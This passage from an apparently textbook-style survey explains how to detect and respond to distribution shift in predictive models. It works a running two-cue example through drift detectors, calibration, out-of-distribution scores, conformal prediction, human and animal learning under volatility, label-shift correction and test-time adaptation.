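This method works only if agreement between networks rises and falls with their accuracy. Two networks that both follow colour agree on every case, both in training and after the reversal, even though their accuracy falls from 85% to 10%.

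Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found the same kind of failure in real image models. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets, typically with 90% of the training images from a majority group and 10% from a minority, and tested them on equal numbers of both. Agreement between models matched accuracy almost perfectly on three datasets without a spurious cue, but it was higher than accuracy on three datasets with one, including Waterbirds, so accuracy predicted from agreement would be too high. The researchers suggest that the models make similar errors because they learn the same spurious cue.

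A controlled experiment also varied how strongly a spurious cue was correlated with the class, while keeping the number of training images at 10,000 and the group sizes fixed. As the correlation became stronger, the relation between majority and minority accuracy became more curved. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. An operator who worries about spurious cues should therefore not be reassured when models agree.

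### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement more cautiously. Two ordinary copies of a network may have the same flaw, so the paper's method, D3M, looks for the strongest disagreement among many plausible variants. It replaces the network's last layer with a probability distribution over possible outputs and draws many sets of answers from it. It measures how often each set differs from the model's own answers and records the highest rate. D3M repeats this on batches of old data to establish which rates are normal, and raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is above, say, the 95th percentile of those rates.

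If nothing has changed, about 5% of batches will then trigger a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues report low false-alarm rates and competitive detection rates on heart-disease records, photographs, tissue images and hospital admissions. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. But the two-cue example violates any such assumption. Answers drawn according to the predictor's confidence would differ from its own answers on about 15% of training cases, and on about 26% of cases when the cues agree only 30% of the time, so with large enough batches D3M would raise an alarm whether colour or shape had failed.

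A few outcomes are enough to escape the problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one. A second model, such as a large language model, supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled cases, and the labelled cases correct its mistakes:

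estimated error = error by synthetic labels, unlabelled cases + (true error − error by synthetic labels, labelled cases)

Suppose the synthetic labels for the two-cue predictor come from a labeller that follows shape. The cues disagree on 70% of cases, so the predictor's error by those labels is 70% whether colour or shape has failed. If colour has failed, the labelled cases show a true error of 90%, so the correction adds 20 points to the 70%. If shape has failed, they show a true error of 15%, so the correction subtracts 55 points.

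The estimate is right on average even when the synthetic labels are bad, but bad labels make it noisier. In this example, using them would be worse than using the labelled cases alone, unless the operator gave them little weight, which the method allows. With good synthetic labels, the operator can detect a failure from fewer true outcomes. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any type of shift and any quality of second model, provided the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. User complaints would not meet this requirement.

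*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the newest of these methods, which monitors text and other data that don't come as a table of cues. The monitor bets on how new data differ from old and revises its guess as more data arrive. The guess can be a pattern in a network's features or a concept that a language model proposes in words. At the same false-alarm level, such monitors detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed guess on three datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes.

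| Method | Outcomes needed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | None after deployment | Share of unchanged batches that trigger an alarm |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few in every batch | Chance of ever raising a false alarm about harm |
| Monitoring by betting | None in the method as described | How often false alarms occur, on average |

The last guarantee is approximate and improves as the operator collects more reference data, though 30 reference cases were enough in the experiments. It also applies to any shift in the data, harmful or not, so opening a children's ward at a clinic could trigger an alarm even if the notes were as accurate as before.

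### Delayed and altered outcomes

The delays calculated above are counted in labelled cases, and waiting for the labels can take longer than detecting the change once they arrive. Nguyen and colleagues' hospital model predicts death within 14 days. At 100 patients a day, it would make 1,400 predictions before anyone knew the full outcomes of the first day's patients. CUSUM would then take less than a day to detect a jump in the error rate from 15% to 90%, but about eight days to detect a rise to 20%. If the hospital could check only one randomly chosen case a day, detecting the smaller rise would take more than two years.

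An operator also cannot use whatever outcomes have arrived, because deaths become known before survivals, and the early outcomes would make the patients seem sicker than they are. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle outcomes that arrive late and in batches, provided the batches are representative.

Sometimes a prediction alters the outcome, as it could have done for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. Only 30 patients deteriorate, so the share of flags that look like errors rises from 40% to 70%, and a monitor that counts errors would raise an alarm because the treatment worked. Conversely, if only flagged patients are tested for a disease, the cases that the model misses may never appear as errors. Hospitals usually can't withhold treatment to measure a model's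 accuracy, but they can record who was treated and compare patients who received similar care. However, the records may not include doctors' reasons for treating someone.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), found that practitioners have not solved these problems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in the spring of 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and paper excerpts into six kinds of monitoring, including functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended.

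For functionality, the barriers Rao and colleagues list are drift detection, a lack of good reference answers and the burden of tracking performance over long periods. Participants also asked whether developers had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Every detector described here needs a baseline of some kind, and a test for harmful shift also needs a tolerance. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects drift monitoring, a question Rao and colleagues record without an answer. This is the general form of the problem of the treated patients.

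The report that NIST (2026) announced in March collects what participants and papers identified as difficult, mainly for generative AI. It doesn't measure how often deployed monitors miss failures or raise false alarms, and it doesn't recommend a detector. The open questions at the time of the announcement included how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. Sequential tests partly settle how often to monitor, because operators can check them after every case without adding false alarms. The cost of obtaining outcomes still limits how many cases they can check.

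## Confidence, prediction sets and abstention under shift

After an alarm about a stream of cases, a doctor still has to decide whether to trust the prediction for the next patient. Many predictors attach a confidence to each answer, which would help with this decision if it dropped on the cases where a cue has failed. A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. The usual way to act on confidence is abstention, where the predictor answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and a person handles the other cases.

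The two-cue predictor, which follows colour, is perfectly calibrated in training.

| | Confidence | Right in training | Right after colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 94% | 94% | 25% |
| Cues disagree | 65% | 65% | 4% |

If the model abstains whenever the cues disagree, it answers 67.5% of the training items and gets 94% of those right. After the correlation between colour and label reverses, it answers 30% of the items and gets 25% of those right. It would get only 10% right by answering everything, so its more confident answers are still more likely to be correct. But a user who chose the threshold for 94% accuracy would now get less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

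### Noise, lack of data and a changed link

Some uncertainty remains however much data a learner has. When the cues agree in training, 6% of the items still belong to the other class, and no predictor limited to these cues could tell which. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle which model is right. One can estimate it by training several models and comparing their answers:

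uncertainty of the average prediction = average uncertainty of the models' predictions + disagreement between the models

The usual measure of uncertainty here is entropy. If two models each give a class a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.47 bits are aleatoric. The other 0.53 bits are epistemic, and more data should reduce them.

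Neither quantity measures the error from a changed link. About 6,750 of 10,000 training items have cues that agree, enough to estimate the 94% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so models trained on different samples of that size would hardly disagree. Yet the correct figure after the reversal is 25%. More data from the training environment would reduce the epistemic uncertainty further but not this error, because those data contain no information about the changed link.

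*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows how a spurious cue can undermine active learning, in which a developer pays for labels on the cases where a model is least certain. If the model has learned the cue, the cue also shapes its uncertainty, so the model can be highly confident on the cases it gets wrong. The developer would then skip the labels that could correct it. The paper demonstrates this with a simple classifier on one invariant and one spurious feature, and with a Bayesian model meant to represent uncertainty better.

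### Calibration in older networks

The standard study of calibration under shift is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They measured it mainly by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts cases into bins by confidence and calculates

Σ over bins: share of cases in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For the two-cue predictor, ECE is 0 in training and 0.64 after the reversal. A low ECE doesn't make a predictor useful, since one that always answered +1 with 50% confidence would have an ECE of 0 in both environments.

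A common repair is temperature scaling, which for two classes divides the log-odds by a number *T* chosen on held-out data. The two-cue predictor is already calibrated on such data, so *T* is 1 and nothing changes. Even someone who knew about the reversal couldn't repair the predictor this way, because no positive *T* can bring its confidence in its answers below 50%, and only 10% of those answers are right after the reversal.

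Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other methods, including ensembles of ten networks trained from different starting points. They tested them on rotated digits, photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, text from unfamiliar sources, and records of ad clicks. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data but poorly under strong shifts. Ensembles did best on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Size alone didn't explain the ensembles' advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve results under medium and strong shifts.

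Most of these tests concern covariate shift, because distorting a photograph leaves its label unchanged. The advertising test is closer to a cue failing, because Ovadia and colleagues replaced a share of the categorical cues with random values, which weakens their link to the outcome. Temperature scaling then gave worse probabilities than no correction, while ensembles still did better than the other methods at most levels of shift. In the two-cue example, though, all ten members of an ensemble would make the same mistake, so averaging them would not correct it. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) studies a more promising mixture, which combines an ordinary model with one trained to be robust. When the spurious cue reverses, the mixture's accuracy falls between those of the two models.

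### Calibration in newer models

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image networks with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On the re-created ImageNet, the recent networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

Confidence rose relative to accuracy in all six networks. In the recent ones, this rise partly cancelled their initial underconfidence, so their results don't mean that they detected the shift. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand can remove this offset and make calibration under shift worse. In EVA, one of the recent networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion, compared with no scaling.

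In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. Networks fine-tuned from broadly pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of the fine-tuned networks were the best calibrated. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration data helped most. Improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on data without the shift.

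Temperature scaling still does little to improve calibration under shift in some newer systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images, and under heavy cloud one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

Language models can state their confidence in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. But on the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones on that benchmark. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models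 on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates, and part of the improvement carried over to science and trivia questions.

In a harder test, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved. Some of the overconfidence may come from the selection, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high. None of these studies of language models reverses a cue, so they show how confidence varies with difficulty and topic but not how it changes when a learned association no longer holds.

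### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection scores how different each input looks from the training data and flags inputs whose scores fall beyond a threshold. Some scores use the model's output. The simplest is the highest class probability, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Other scores use the features the network computes. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest class, adjusting for how widely the training features spread in each direction.

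Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no refinement of these scores will make them reliable. The first kind measures whether the model is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and the second measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat.

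In one study, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The study also tested 14 ImageNet models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, scores based on the model's answer accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images can also score as unfamiliar, for instance when a photograph shows objects from several classes and more than one label is right.

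Defenders of detection have proposed several improvements, and Li and colleagues test them in turn:

- Training a network to be unsure about sample foreign images improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cost more than 10% of the network's accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for foreign inputs like those in training. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other", the network recognized bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
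- Measuring epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the training set grew. With unlimited data this uncertainty disappears, although foreign inputs don't.
- Pretraining on large and varied data did help, as Li and colleagues concede. Even for the largest model they tested, however, a classifier trained on both familiar and foreign features still had an error of more than 5% in the hardest comparison.

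A user may also care only about avoiding wrong answers, not about where an input came from, and this is a better defence of confidence scores than any of the refinements. For that user, uncertainty about the label is relevant, and an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly needs no flag. Li and colleagues count it as a failure that a language model trained on MultiNLI sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs in another dataset, SNLI. But both datasets use the same three labels, so many of the model's answers could have been right. An input from a class the model has never seen should be flagged whether the goal is to avoid wrong answers or to detect unfamiliar inputs, because every label the model can give it is wrong.

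A reversed cue defeats both purposes. Every combination of shape and colour in deployment also occurred in training, so even a detector that knew both distributions exactly could use only the higher rate of disagreement between the cues. This gives an AUC of 0.69 for telling a deployment item from a training item. The detector would treat items whose cues agree as more familiar, but the predictor is wrong on three-quarters of those items in deployment.

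### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes another approach. It gives a set of possible outcomes, large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate, without requiring the model's own confidence to be accurate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, credit Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues with developing it in the 1990s. The quickest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a numerical outcome:

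1. Fit a predictor on one part of the data.
2. Run it on a separate calibration set of *n* cases and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α, and find the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is (1 − α) × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report every value within that distance of the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts the length of taxi rides, and its errors on nine calibration rides were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 15 minutes. For a miss rate of 20%, *k* is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 10 minutes. If the model predicts 30 minutes for the next ride, the reported range is 20 to 40 minutes. For a miss rate of 10%, the range would be 15 to 45 minutes. For 5%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the range would not be finite.

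The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under this assumption, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it is among the eight smallest with 80% probability. A poor model would still reach 80%, but with wider ranges.

Coverage is an average over all cases, so a method with 90% coverage could cover 95% of cases in a large group and only 45% in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a proof that no method can close this gap in general. If the cues vary continuously, a method that guarantees the coverage at every value of the cues, under any distribution, must give prediction ranges of infinite average length.

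In classification, a prediction set is a list of labels. With an allowed miss rate of 10%, the two-cue predictor's set contains one label when the cues agree and both labels when they disagree, which amounts to abstaining. The set contains the right label for 96% of training items, and for 77.5% of items after colour reverses. The second figure is that high only because 70% of the items now get both labels, which always include the right one. Among the 30% that get a single label, that label is right 25% of the time.

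### Weighting for covariate shift

If only the mix of cues has changed, Tibshirani and colleagues show that weighting the calibration errors restores the guarantee. Each calibration case gets a weight *w*, which says how many times more common its cues are in the new environment than in the old. Case *i* then counts for

*w*ᵢ / (sum of the calibration weights + weight of the new case)

To be cautious, the method assigns the new case's own share to an infinitely large error. The limit is the smallest error at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α.

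Suppose the three taxi rides with the largest errors took place in rush hour, and rush-hour rides rise from a third of all rides to two-thirds. Each of those three rides now has a weight of 2 and each of the other six a weight of 0.5, so the calibration weights add up to 9. A new rush-hour ride adds its own weight of 2, which brings the total to 11. Errors of up to 10 minutes account for 7/11 of the total weight, or 64%, and errors of up to 15 minutes for 9/11, or 82%. The range for a miss rate of 20% therefore widens from 10 minutes either side to 15.

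Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target coverage of 90%, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after a simulated one. Weighting raised coverage after the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier that distinguished old cues from new ones. Weighting also made coverage vary more between splits, because uneven weights reduce the effective size of the calibration set. A common estimate of that size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which gives 81 / 13.5 = 6 for the nine taxi rides.

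The guarantee requires that P(Y | X) stay the same and, as *KMM-CP* (2026) restates, that the calibration data include every kind of cue that occurs in the new environment. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a version for label shift, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Neither version covers a reversed cue. In the two-cue example, weighting for the new mix of cues leaves every set unchanged. The calculation now predicts that 98% of the sets will contain the right label, but the true figure is still 77.5%.

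### Adjusting the sets as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the shift but require the true outcome after each prediction. They replace the fixed miss rate with an adjustable one, αₜ, and update it after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next set, and a success raises it by 0.0005. A larger step responds faster but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

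If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every possible outcome and can't miss, so αₜ must rise again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss. These limits on αₜ force misses and successes to balance over time, and Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* cases

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T* × γ)

This holds for any sequence of data, including one in which a cue reverses. With the settings above and α₁ equal to the target, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000.

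They tested the method on daily stock-price volatility, again with a target of 90%. A version with a fixed miss rate failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to the target. They chose the four stocks they show because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined. In a simulation of the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west, the fixed version's coverage dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive version's stayed near 90%.

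*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it concerns only the average over the stream. Misses can cluster in the period when accuracy matters most. If αₜ starts at 10% and a sudden change makes every set miss, it takes 23 misses in a row before the sets become wide enough to include everything. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that coverage can stay too low in some states of the environment and too high in others.

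The guarantee also does not protect particular groups, since the same αₜ applies to everyone. If the prediction sets omitted the true label for every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for 5.3% of the other patients, the overall miss rate would still be about 10%.

When the colour is reversed, average coverage can be correct even though most single-label sets are wrong. If the predictor and its calibration scores stay as they were, αₜ settles around a level at which the sets alternate between containing both labels and containing one. About 87% of items get both labels, and the other 13% get a single label that is right a quarter of the time. Overall coverage therefore meets the 90% target, but a user who acts on the single labels is wrong as often as before.

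Smaller and more useful sets require a better predictor, so Gibbs and Candès refit theirs on recent data in the stock experiment. Both the refitting and the update need each outcome soon after its prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

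## Relearning after a shift

Adjusting the prediction sets doesn't repair a predictor whose cue has failed. To become accurate again, the predictor has to change how it uses the cue, and the simplest way is to keep learning from errors in deployment. Suppose the two-cue predictor keeps a running estimate of colour's validity and updates it by the delta rule after each outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

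The result is 1 if colour was right and 0 otherwise. When the true validity falls from 85% to 10%, the expected estimate after *n* cases is 0.10 + 0.75 × (1 − learning rate)^*n*.

| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases until the estimate is below 75% | 2 | 15 |
| Cases until it is below 50% | 6 | 63 |
| Cases until it is below 25% | 16 | 161 |
| Standard deviation when nothing changes | 0.08 | 0.025 |

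When colour is right less than 75% of the time, shape is the better cue. When colour is right less than 25% of the time, the best rule is to predict the opposite of what it indicates. The faster learner's estimate of colour's accuracy crosses these thresholds about ten times sooner than the slower learner's, but it also fluctuates more in a stable environment. While colour is still right 85% of the time, the 75% threshold is only 1.2 standard deviations away for the faster learner, compared with four for the slower one, so the faster learner will often abandon colour while it is still the better cue.

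### Volatility and noise

No fixed learning rate suits both a stable environment and a changing one. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust their rate. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. A delta rule fitted to their choices had a higher learning rate in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first.

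Behrens and colleagues compared people with a Bayesian learner, a program that estimates both the chance that blue is correct and how quickly that chance changes. A run of surprises raises its estimate of volatility, which makes the next outcome count for more. Its learning rates were within one standard error of people's. It predicted 87% of people's choices, compared with 85% for a delta rule with one fitted learning rate per person and 86% for a delta rule with a separate rate for each phase. The differences are small, but the Bayesian learner had no learning rate fitted to the data.

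A surprise can also be bad luck. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, separate expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue, from unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the environment itself changes. Someone who watches weather forecasts expects an occasional wrong one, but a sharp drop in their reliability is a reason to look for other information. In their model, a learner whose cue has just been wrong should conclude that the context has changed if

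doubt about the cue > (1 − validity) / (1.5 − validity)

Doubt is the estimated probability that the learner is relying on the wrong cue. The threshold is 2% for a cue with 99% validity, 23% for colour at 85%, and 33% for shape at 75%. One failure of a nearly perfect cue can therefore be enough to make the learner stop relying on it, while a failure of shape has little effect.

Yu and Dayan propose that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with norepinephrine. In an earlier experiment, rats given a drug that raises norepinephrine were quicker to switch from spatial to visual cues in a maze. Yu and Dayan warn that the same readiness to switch can impair performance when the task hasn't changed.

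The best learning rate depends on volatility and noise together. If the quantity being tracked takes random steps of variance *v* and each observation adds noise of variance *s*, the best rate settles at

(√(*q*² + 4*q*) − *q*) / 2, where *q* = *v* / *s*

The best rate is 0.10 when *q* is 0.01 and 0.27 when *q* is 0.1. Doubling both variances makes the errors larger but leaves the best rate unchanged. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* that much of the earlier research had considered learning about only one of the two variances.

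People don't separate volatility from noise well. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied the two independently for 70 people. Participants' learning rates rose with volatility, as they should, but didn't consistently fall with noise. When volatility was low, more noise even raised them. An ideal Bayesian learner made both adjustments correctly, but behaved much more like the participants once Pulcu and Browning made its estimates of volatility and noise coarser. They conclude that people mistake some of the noise for volatility.

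*The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (McCoy and Lawson, 2025) found that volatility raised learning rates only when noise was low, first with 80 people and then in a preregistered replication with 160. Another experiment, in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, found lower learning rates in the volatile environment, although an optimal learner would have raised its rate. The 2007 result is therefore less general than it first seemed. People can adjust their learning rates to volatility, but whether they do depends on the task and how noisy it is.

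### Extinction and renewal

The running estimate stores only its current value. Once it has fallen to 10%, it holds no record that colour used to be right 85% of the time, so if colour becomes reliable again, the predictor has to relearn this from the beginning.

Animals seem to retain more of what they learned before a shift. A rat that has learned to fear a tone because it precedes a shock gradually stops fearing the tone when the shocks stop, which psychologists call extinction. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews the evidence that the original learning survives extinction, whereas in the Rescorla-Wagner equation the tone loses its strength. In the best-known design, a rat learns to fear the tone in one box, A, and loses the fear in another, B. The fear returns when the rat is put back in box A. This is called ABA renewal, after the order of the boxes. Fear can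 also return in a third box (ABC renewal), though less strongly.

More extinction doesn't prevent renewal. In one experiment that Bouton describes, the fear had gone after about 20 of 84 tones without a shock, yet it returned in the original box. Other researchers found renewal after more than 160 such trials, and as much after 100 as after 20. An extinguished fear can also return because time has passed or because the rat receives a shock without the tone. Bouton concludes that extinction adds a second meaning to the tone, and that the context determines which meaning the animal retrieves. A reminder of extinction can help the animal retrieve the newer meaning. *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal* (Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa, 2025) found that a stimulus associated with extinction reduced renewal in college students.

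Renewal alone doesn't prove that there are two memories, because the Rescorla-Wagner equation can produce it if the box counts as a cue. Suppose the box is as noticeable as the tone and the shock supports a total strength of 1. After conditioning, the tone and box A have a strength of 0.5 each. Extinction in box B lowers the tone to 0.25 and box B to −0.25. Their total is then zero, so there is no error left to learn from and further extinction trials change nothing. The tone and box together have a strength of 0.75 in box A and 0.25 in a new box, which matches ABA renewal being stronger than renewal in a new box.

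This version fails when conditioning and extinction both take place in box A and the test takes place in box B. The associative strengths of the tone and box A both fall to zero, so the equation predicts no renewal. Bouton cites experiments that did find renewal in this design, though he notes that it is harder to detect. But in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats trained with a reward responded less in the new context. The equation also can't account for a response that recovers through the passage of time alone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* examines modified versions of the equation.

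### Storing old regimes or overwriting them

A learner that stores each set of relations separately can explain renewal more directly. In 2010, Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, proposed that an animal sorts its experiences into groups, each with its own hidden cause. Before considering what happens on a trial, the model gives these probabilities to its cause:

an old cause: (trials already assigned to it) / (trials so far + α)

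a new cause: α / (trials so far + α)

A larger α makes new causes more likely. The model then compares how well each cause explains the tone, the shock and the box. Suppose α is 1 and a rat has had 20 trials with a tone and a shock in box A, all assigned to one cause. If the next trial has the tone but no shock, the model gives a new cause a probability of 10% in box A and 69% in box B. The model therefore tends to assign extinction trials in box B to a new cause and leave the old one intact. When the rat returns to box A, the box makes the old cause more likely again, so the model predicts a shock.

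Gershman and colleagues add that renewal doesn't depend on context in younger animals, or in animals with damage to the hippocampus before training. They suggest that these animals are less able to infer new causes. An animal that assigned everything to one cause would have to revise its old learning instead of preserving it. *The computational nature of memory modification* develops this idea by proposing that an old memory changes when its cause seems to be active again, and a new one forms when no known cause predicts the data well enough. A slow drift may therefore overwrite an old memory that a sudden change would have preserved.

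Storing old rules helps when conditions recur. Suppose colour reverses every winter, and the two-cue predictor has stored one rule for each season. A misleading colour is six times as likely in winter (90%) as in summer (15%). Even if the predictor initially gives a 99% probability that it is still summer, three misleading colours in a row raise the probability of winter to 69%. The predictor can then use its stored winter rule at once, whereas the running estimate needs about 16 cases at a rate of 0.1 and 161 at a rate of 0.01.

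A predictor that stores a rule for each regime may misidentify the current one. If colour's validity fell to 50% for the first time, neither stored rule would be right, and a predictor that couldn't create a new one would keep switching between the two. Overwriting the old rule needs less memory and can't bring back an obsolete rule by mistake.

### Correcting the frequency of outcomes

Under label shift, the operator can correct the old predictions after estimating the new frequency of the outcomes, which takes no new labels. If the medical test described earlier is still right for 90% of the people in each group,

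share of positives = 0.9 × share with the condition + 0.1 × share without it

share with the condition = (share of positives − 0.1) / 0.8

If a test is positive for 90% of people with a condition and 10% of people without it, and 18% of a new population test positive, then 10% of that population have the condition. If the model was trained where 50% had it, the operator adds the change in the condition's log-odds to the log-odds of every prediction. This corrects the predicted risk after a positive test from 90% to 50%. For more than two outcomes, the same method uses a table of how often the model confuses each outcome with each of the others.

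A weak predictor makes the estimate unreliable. With 1,000 people, the estimated 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the test were right only 55% of the time in each group, the divisor would be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the standard error would be about 16 points.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible estimate, which shows that its assumption is false. If only 5% of people tested positive, it would estimate that −6% had the condition. The colour reversal produces no impossible estimate. The predictor assigns half the items to each class both before and after the reversal, so the method correctly estimates that the classes are equally common and does not correct the predictor's mistakes.

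### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, typically with unlabelled inputs alone. Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. It has two parts:

1. Recalculate the mean and variance of the network's features from the current batch of inputs, and use these to standardize the features.
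2. Adjust the scale and offset of each feature by gradient descent to reduce the average entropy of the predictions.

This can help if, for instance, fog weakens the features of photographs but leaves most of the confident predictions correct. The first part returns the features to their usual scale, and the second favours features that separate the classes clearly.

It makes things worse in the two-cue example. Recalculating the mean and variance has no effect, because each colour and each shape is as common as before. Reducing the entropy does have an effect. The predictor starts with log-odds of 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape, and the cues now agree on 30% of items. A small step changes the weights by

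colour: +0.145 × step size

shape: −0.056 × step size

To become more confident when the cues agree, the predictor needs larger weights on both. When they disagree, it needs a larger difference between the weights. The cues now disagree on most items, so the weight on shape falls. The answers still follow colour and are still right 10% of the time, but the predictor's confidence in them keeps rising.

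If shape had started with the larger weight, the same calculation would have strengthened shape. Tent reinforces whichever cue already decides the answer, because entropy doesn't depend on the true outcomes. Using only the most confident predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because they are for the items on which the cues agree, and three-quarters of those predictions are wrong.

### A few labels from the new environment

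Even a few labels can solve this problem. With 32 labelled items from after the reversal, the operator can estimate colour's validity as 10% with a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to show that colour has failed. But 32 labels would be too few to tell a drop to 80% from no drop, because the standard error would be 7 points.

The new labels also need enough weight in training. If the operator added the 32 items to 10,000 old ones and retrained, colour's validity in the pooled data would still be 84.8%, and the predictor would keep relying on colour. Training the old model further on only the new items avoids this, but a model with many weights can fit 32 items in many ways. It helps to have features that let the model adapt with only a few changes.

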